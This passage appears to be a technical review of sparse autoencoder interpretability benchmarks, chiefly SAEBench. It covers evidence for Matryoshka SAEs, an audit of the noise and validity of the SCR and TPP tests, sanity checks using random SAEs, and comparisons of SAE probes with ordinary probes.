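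The evidence from real models is more mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared eight designs from the suite at a width of 16k, counting an older and a newer version of ReLU separately. Newer designs did slightly better with probes on 16 latents, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test gave probes more latents and used narrower SAEs than SAEBench's main comparison, and both choices could hide an advantage for Matryoshka. Since Chanin also found SCR and TPP unreliable, the main evidence for Matryoshka is its results on absorption and RAVEL.

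Developers have still adopted the design. Gemma Scope 2, the collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, combines JumpReLU with a Matryoshka loss, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

### Width, sparsity and training data

As SAEs widen from 4k to 65k latents, loss recovered and automated interpretability scores improve for every design. Absorption gets worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR also declines for most designs but generally improves for Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues attribute these declines to feature splitting, which the Matryoshka hierarchy limits. In Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, reconstruction and interpretability also improve with width while absorption, SCR and TPP get worse, on both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

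The SCR result could be an artefact, because 20 ablated latents are a smaller fraction of a wider SAE. Karvonen and colleagues therefore compared widths of 16k and 65k with 5 to 500 ablated latents. Most designs without a hierarchy still did worse at 65k, but ReLU improved with width, starting from the lowest scores of any design. Each comparison ablated the same number of latents at both widths, so the fractions still differed. In the beta, Karvonen and colleagues came closer to equalising them by taking each TopK SAE's best SCR result over several ablation sizes, and wider SAEs still had no clear advantage.

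No single L0 is best for everything:

| L0 | Tests that tend to favour it |
|---|---|
| Low | Automated interpretability |
| Moderate | Sparse probing, SCR |
| High | Loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL, TPP |

Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 active latents per token as a compromise. Scores on RAVEL and TPP continue to improve above 400, well outside the range researchers normally use, possibly because an SAE with very few active latents has to represent several concepts with each one.

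These patterns come mostly from Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia-160M, reconstruction follows the same trends, but Matryoshka has no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues say this is probably because the model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the tests to work well. That is plausible, but the SCR advantage has still been shown on only one of the suite's two models.

More training data may not change the scores much. Karvonen and colleagues tested TopK and ReLU SAEs at several points in training and found that many scores were close to their final level after 50 million of the 500 million tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on 5 to 500 million tokens and found that reconstruction approached its final level early. Absorption scores were often better with less data, so undertraining probably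 does not explain why wide SAEs score poorly on absorption. The latents changed much more than the scores, so two SAEs can have similar scores but largely different latents. After 5 million tokens, only 2% of the latents in a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B closely matched those of the 500-million-token version, and after 50 million, 29% did.

### The reversal on ReLU and absorption

In the beta results, ReLU SAEs showed less absorption than the newer TopK and JumpReLU designs. Karvonen and colleagues presented this as a warning about the proxy metrics, saying that the field had adopted designs with better reconstruction without noticing that they made absorption worse.

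For the full version, Karvonen and colleagues replaced their ReLU training method, which followed Anthropic's original 2023 SAE work, with Anthropic's improved method from April 2024. The new ReLU SAEs had the highest absorption of any design. After some inspection, the researchers concluded that the earlier result came from dead latents, which never fire. An SAE with many dead latents has fewer specific latents to absorb the general ones, so it behaves somewhat like a narrower SAE. The researchers had already mentioned the dead latents in the beta as a fault they planned to fix.

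The explanation fits the effect of width, but Karvonen and colleagues do not report an experiment that varies only the share of dead latents. They also changed the absorption formula between the two releases. A training flaw that left part of the SAE unused looked like an advantage of the design, which shows how much a ranking can depend on the training recipe.

### A newer design with higher scores

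Most SAE encoders compute each latent from a single projection of the activation, which makes concepts with overlapping directions hard to tell apart. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) removes the encoder. Its model, BeFOND, starts with a guess about which latents are active and revises it over several steps. When one latent accounts for part of the activation, latents that overlap with it receive less support from that part.

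BeFOND was tested on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at widths up to 524k. At the largest width, it scored 0.827 on RAVEL, against 0.748 for BatchTopK. On the 113 sae-probes tasks, it scored 0.789 with one latent, against 0.774 for Matryoshka. The differences were smaller with five latents. BeFOND also improved more with width than the other designs did, but its repeated steps need more computation.

In this comparison, BatchTopK scored higher than Matryoshka on RAVEL, the reverse of their order in SAEBench. Vafaii and colleagues used much wider SAEs, trained them on a tenth of the data and preprocessed the activations differently, so the two results don't directly conflict, but they make it doubtful that Matryoshka leads on RAVEL under all conditions.

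### SAEBench's own reference points

To tell whether any SAE is worth using, we also have to compare SAEs with methods that work without one, and Karvonen and colleagues include a few. One is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They treat its 2,304 components for Gemma-2-2B as latents. Together the components reconstruct every activation perfectly, but nearly all are active on every token. On automated interpretability, SAE latents score well above PCA components, and also above the model's neurons and the individual entries of its activations.

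In sparse probing on Gemma-2-2B, all SAEs do significantly better than the best single entry of the activation, which gives an accuracy of 0.65, but this is a weak baseline. A probe that uses the whole activation is a stronger one, and it reached an accuracy of 0.94 on Pythia-1B, another small research model. For RAVEL, the baseline is a supervised method that learns directions from labelled examples instead of taking them from an SAE. It scored 0.87, compared with 0.706 for the Gemma Scope SAE in Chanin's audit.

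Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks. They kept those tasks to cover a range of abilities, and consider some, including sparse probing and absorption, to be diagnostic, meaning that a better score can indicate a better SAE even if an SAE isn't the right tool for the task.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues made the most thorough comparison on one practical task, detecting a concept from a model's activations. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B. The 113 datasets they collected, which later went into sae-probes, cover subjects from grammar to front-page headlines. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents, chosen by the same rule as in SAEBench's sparse probing. The baselines used the ordinary activations and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural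 networks.

With so many methods, some SAE probe will do best on some dataset by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its result on separate test data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. The difference in test results estimates what a practitioner would gain from having SAEs.

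With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. This result alone would not count heavily against SAEs, since ordinary probes have all they need under such conditions. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, where a small set of meaningful latents might prevent a probe from learning accidental patterns. They tried four:

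| Condition | What they changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted test data | Test texts altered, for example by translation, on 8 datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

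For the last two conditions, they compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data.

In one case from the shifted data, a latent that appeared to represent "living room" identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, scoring 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.64 on French translations because the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. Its description was accurate for English but too broad, since it also covered the French phrase.

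Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the choice of baseline may explain it. SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets when they could use the whole text and ordinary probes could use only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% when ordinary probes could also use the whole text. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team report that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared against a stronger baseline.

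### Steering and other tasks

Results on other tasks are similar. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) tested methods of steering a model's output towards a concept and found that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts this result. It used a supervised procedure to select and label latents, which brought SAEs close to AxBench's reference result from LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. The choice of latents therefore explains part of the poor result, but supervised selection gives up some of the appeal of SAEs, which is that they find concepts without labels.

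*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests whether a method can locate the variables that a model uses in a computation. Distributed alignment search, a supervised method, did best, and SAE latents did no better than the model's neurons. SAEBench uses a version of the same method as its supervised reference for RAVEL, so results from both benchmarks indicate that labels, when available, lead to better directions than an SAE finds alone.

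In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. Ordinary linear probes did better and needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

Marks, a co-author of SAEBench, objected in a comment that such experiments do not test SAEs fairly. Even an SAE that broke activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that generalise better, because a good probe may depend on many concepts. Nanda, who worked on both SAEBench and the DeepMind study, replied that he would have accepted a slightly worse result, but that the large gap, along with failures in several other tasks, suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Marks's objection makes a failed probe weaker evidence against an SAE, but it doesn't give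 practitioners a reason to prefer SAE probes.

Both saw more promise for SAEs in tasks where nobody has labelled the concept in advance. Researchers have to choose a concept before they can train a probe for it, but they can find new concepts by looking at which latents are active. For example, in a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent that separated the two classes fired mainly on punctuation, which led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Another latent exposed wrong labels in a grammar dataset, and it classified the mislabelled sentences considerably better than logistic regression did. Ordinary probes could also have led them to both problems, so these cases show that SAEs can help with discovery, but not that they are necessary for it.

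Marks expects the greater benefit to come from removing a known but unwanted cue when no labelled data isolates it. SHIFT, the method behind SCR, does this for gender in biographies. Marks accepts that this success is less impressive because deleting gendered words from the text also works well. He still thinks SHIFT could help with cues that simple deletion can't remove, but he is now less confident that it will.

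## How reliable the scores are

In May 2026, Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, published an audit of six of its tests: automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and both versions of sparse probing. The audit excludes absorption, which measures one fault rather than overall quality, and unlearning, which needs chat models. Chanin checked whether each test gives the same score when repeated, whether the score rises as an SAE trains, and whether it tracks SAE quality on artificial data whose true features are known. He concludes that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP, and that sae-probes, one of the two versions of sparse probing, is the most reliable of the six. The audit also bears on SAEBench's main finding, because SCR gave Matryoshka SAEs one of their largest leads.

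### Reseed noise

Each test makes some random choices, such as which latents to sample. Fixing the seed makes the score reproducible but hides how much it depends on those choices. Chanin scored the same Gemma Scope SAE (about 65,000 latents) with five different seeds, so any spread in the scores is noise.

The spread determines how large a gap between two SAEs has to be before it means anything. Suppose a researcher scores two SAEs once each, and each score has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The variances add, so the difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. Five runs give only an estimate $s$ of $\sigma$, so the 95% cut-off comes from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. It is 2.776 instead of the usual 1.96, and the smallest reliable difference is:

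$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2}\, s \approx 3.93\, s$$

For TPP with 50 ablated latents, $s$ is 0.021 and the threshold is 0.083. If one SAE scores 0.09 and another 0.15, the second score is two-thirds higher, but the gap of 0.06 could easily be noise.

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
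| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.06 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

With 20 latents, the setting behind SAEBench's main results, the TPP threshold is larger than this SAE's entire score. Averaging over several seeds helps. With $S$ seeds per SAE, the threshold becomes:

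$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S}$$

This gives about $2.27s$ for three seeds and $1.46s$ for five. The audit's appendix has the same formula but gives the results as $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which are too low. By the formula, using five seeds lowers the threshold for TPP with 50 latents from 0.083 to about 0.031.

These thresholds are a rule of thumb, because noise depends on the SAE. Chanin tested four SAEs from three model families, and the standard deviation differed between them by a factor of about two for SCR with 10 latents, but by more than eight for SCR with 500 and TPP with 50. The formula also assumes that the two scores have independent errors. SAEBench normally trains its probes once and reuses them for every SAE, so some of the error may cancel when comparing two SAEs, and the threshold may be too strict. However, shared probes could also bias every comparison towards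 the same design.

RAVEL's overall score varies much less across seeds than the cause and isolation scores it averages. The cause score has a standard deviation of 0.019 and the isolation score 0.018, while their mean varies by only 0.001. The two scores must therefore move in almost exactly opposite directions, so the seed mostly affects how an edit trades one against the other. A difference in cause or isolation alone is reliable only if it is at least about 0.07.

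### Scores during training

For the second check, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens, with L0 values of 50 and 100, and scored 28 checkpoints of each SAE. Reconstruction, automated interpretability, both versions of sparse probing and the overall RAVEL score improved during training, but SCR and TPP with 500 latents fell for all four SAEs. With 10 latents, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

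SAEBench's own training curves did not reveal a decline in the SCR score. Karvonen and colleagues followed only TopK and ReLU SAEs of width 16k, stopped at 500 million tokens, and had just two checkpoints after the first 50 million. A decline of 0.065 per billion tokens would lower the score by about 0.03 between 50 million and 500 million tokens, which is roughly the smallest difference that a single run of SCR can detect.

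Some aspects of an SAE may really get worse with more training, so a falling score does not prove that a test is broken. Ghosh and colleagues found that absorption scores were often better with less training data. Longer training might also spread a concept over more latents, so that ablating a fixed number removes less of it. But SCR and TPP with 500 latents favour SAEs that have barely trained, which a general measure of quality should not do.

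Chanin also trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested groups each training step used, from one to four. This is closer to the choices that developers usually face. Each version was trained three times, so the variation in a score could be split into differences between versions, differences between training runs of the same version, and fluctuation between checkpoints. Differences between versions accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in only seven of 34 measures, counting each number of latents separately. Pure noise would produce a share that large less than once in a thousand trials. Four of the seven were basic measures (three of reconstruction and the share of latents that ever fire). The others were sae-probes with one and with five latents, and the overall RAVEL score.

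For SCR with 20 latents, the SAE version accounted for 15% of the variation in scores and the training run for 68%. For ordinary sparse probing with one latent, the figures were 5% and 71%. Repeating the test on the same SAE would not remove the variation between training runs, because that variation comes from training the SAE again. A researcher who trains each version only once could easily mistake a lucky run for a better design.

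The best version also differed from test to test. The average rank correlation between measures, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.44 for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs but only 0.08 for the four similar ones. Four SAEs is a small sample, and these four may be almost equally good, in which case the low correlation would not be a fault in the tests. The result is still a problem for anyone who wants to use SAEBench to choose between small variations.

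### SAEs scored against known features

A test can be steady and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin used *SynthSAEBench*, whose artificial activations come from a known set of features. The standard version has 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions. Each activation $a$ is a sum of a few of them:

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength (zero if the feature is inactive), and $b$ is a constant vector. Some features are much more common than others. About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only when its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Each parent can have at most one active child at a time. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because real SAEs probably also have too few latents to represent everything in a language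 model.

Two scores measure how well an SAE recovers the true features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarity between their directions. The F1 score measures whether latents fire when their matching features are active, penalizing both missed and false activations. A latent with the right direction that fires too often lowers F1 but not MCC, so an SAE can do well on one score and poorly on the other.

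Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs and built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. This check does not cover automated interpretability or RAVEL, because they need real language. The table gives the rank correlation between each test and MCC.

| Test | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features | +0.70 with 1 latent, +0.76 with 4, +0.49 with 16 |
| TPP | −0.03 with 10 latents, +0.46 with 100, +0.60 with 500 |
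| SCR | +0.65 with 10 latents, −0.15 with 100, −0.64 with 500 |

Sparse probing scores track SAE quality fairly well, but they saturate early. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the test could hardly distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones.

TPP with 10 latents has no relation to MCC, and its correlation with F1 is −0.69. It tracks MCC best with 500 latents, but at that setting the score falls as an SAE is trained on a real model. Changing the number of latents therefore does not fix TPP.

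With 10 latents ablated, SCR tracks MCC, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs still score higher than a perfect SAE built from the true features. With 500 ablated, better SAEs tend to score worse. This is probably because a good SAE holds the unwanted cue in very few latents, so ablating 500 mostly removes other information that the classifier needs. The artificial test probably exaggerates this problem, since 500 latents are 12% of these SAEs but less than 1% of an SAE of width 65k.

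Chanin also reports that the correlation for SCR with 10 latents ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 as the artificial data changed, for example when features became more common. This is weaker evidence than it looks because each variation had only five trained SAEs. With five SAEs, a correlation of 0.90 or more in either direction arises by chance about one time in twelve.

### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested whether SAEs have to learn meaningful directions to score well. They trained three versions of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, each with one part held at or near its random starting values. The first had fixed random decoder directions, and the second had a fixed random encoder. In the third, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

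The best scores from these versions nearly matched those of fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. However, these scores came from different versions. Among BatchTopK SAEs, the version with fixed decoder directions scored 0.69 on sparse probing but 0.55 on RAVEL, while the version with limited movement scored 0.66 on sparse probing and 0.73 on RAVEL. Across two models and three layers, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

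The limit on movement is also looser than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of about 0.6 to an unrelated learned direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, so the latent can still learn a good deal. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31, RAVEL fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and sparse probing from 0.66 to 0.64. These losses are small for such a tight restriction, so their main point still holds that a good score is weak evidence that the decoder directions are those of the model's own concepts.

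Some of the RAVEL comparisons with random versions are uninformative because the fully trained SAEs had little success at the layers tested. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every version, including the fully trained SAEs, scored between 0.48 and 0.54, about the same as an edit that changes nothing.

At first sight, the controls in Chanin's audit point the other way. An SAE with a random encoder and a random decoder, adjusted to the same L0 as a Gemma Scope SAE of width 16k, scored lower on all six tests:

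| Test | Gemma Scope SAE | Fully random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.002 |

The TPP gap is about as large as noise alone could produce in the three runs behind each figure. The other gaps are clear.

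The two studies' results are consistent because Korznikov and colleagues froze only one part of each SAE and let the rest adapt to it. With a fixed random decoder, the encoder can still learn to fire on recognisable kinds of text. Sparse probing and automated interpretability measure only this, so shuffling a trained SAE's decoder left both scores unchanged. RAVEL also needs a decoder that matches the encoder. Shuffling destroys that match, but training the encoder around a fixed decoder preserves some of it. The tests can therefore detect an SAE that has learned nothing, but they are much less able to show that an SAE has learned the right directions.

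The fully random SAE also provides a more realistic baseline for the scores. Chance level in two-class probing is 0.5, but five latents picked from 16,000 random ones reach about 0.74, because for any concept some latents will match it by luck. The random SAE's interpretability score of 0.69 is close to the 0.71 that a judge would get by always answering "no".

Karvonen and colleagues had randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy with untrained weights. The SAEs from the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR, and slightly better on automated interpretability, but the SAEs from the untrained model did better on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading this as a fault in TPP, because probes on the untrained model are less accurate before any ablation. But TPP measures how much accuracy an ablation removes,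 and a less accurate probe has less accuracy to lose, so this should lower the score if anything. The result is consistent with the audit's doubts about TPP.

### Replies to the audit

Some of the audit's most striking failures for SCR and TPP occur with 500 ablated latents. Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that the metrics' usual patterns break down at that number. These failures therefore matter less for SAEBench's main results, which use 20.

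The audit's appendices also cover the tests at 20. SCR looks better there than in the audit's headline results, with modest reseed noise and a correlation with MCC that is still positive. It also separated the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs fairly consistently across checkpoints. However, its score fell during training for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.070 per billion tokens. TPP at 20 rose during training for three of the four SAEs, but only slightly. On both Gemma Scope SAEs in the audit, it is too noisy for single runs to be useful.

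SAEBench recommends comparing designs at several values of L0, which somewhat reduces the effect of noise. A design that scores highest at six values is less likely to have done so by chance than one that scores highest at only one. But comparing designs at more values won't correct a test that consistently measures the wrong property.

*SynthSAEBench*, which uses artificial data, assumes that every feature is a single linear direction. This may not be true of all concepts in a language model, and nobody knows how many features or how much hierarchy would be realistic. Chanin worked on both the audit and this benchmark, so the benchmark is not an independent check. The case against TPP does not depend on artificial data, because the noise and training results come from a real model. The case against SCR at 20 latents is less secure, because the clearest evidence that SCR rewards worse SAEs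 comes from artificial data and larger ablations.

### The Matryoshka result without SCR and TPP

Without SCR and TPP, the case for Matryoshka SAEs rests on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Sparse probing adds little because, according to Karvonen and colleagues, its scores fall in a narrow range and hardly separate the designs. In the audit, the smallest reliable difference in sparse probing scores with one latent is 0.035.

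RAVEL is precise enough to detect small leads, but Matryoshka's lead may depend on the conditions. Vafaii and colleagues found BatchTopK ahead of Matryoshka in much wider SAEs. Results from partly random SAEs also make the lead harder to interpret. If an SAE whose directions stay close to random can match a trained one on RAVEL, a higher score does not establish that a design has found better directions.

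The absorption results are the strongest remaining evidence. The audit did not test absorption, so its reseed noise is unknown. But the gap that Bussmann and colleagues measured between Matryoshka and BatchTopK is several times larger than any of the thresholds for the 65k-width Gemma Scope SAE, and Matryoshka's design has a clear mechanism for reducing absorption. The main uncertainty is whether the benefit extends beyond first-letter spelling.

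Tests on artificial data could answer that more general question, but their results conflict. In *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka beats four other designs on both MCC and F1, and does so in most variations of the data. Matryoshka's best F1 is about 0.88, while supervised probes reach 0.97. The data is also hierarchical, which is the kind of structure Matryoshka was designed for.

Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs recovered features much worse on simpler artificial data with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. TopK SAEs recovered 43%. The task may be unrealistically hard, because random directions overlap more in 100 dimensions than in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304.

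They then trained the same four designs on *SynthSAEBench* data, and Matryoshka came last. With 100 active latents, the average similarity between true features and their closest latents was 0.38 for Matryoshka and 0.83 for TopK. The original study did not include TopK, used a different measure of recovery, and modified Matryoshka's training to reduce the number of dead latents. Any of these differences could contribute to the disagreement, but the missing TopK comparison cannot explain all of it, because BatchTopK also beat Matryoshka in the later study. Matryoshka's advantage on absorption is therefore much better established than the broader claim that it recovers a model's concepts more accurately.
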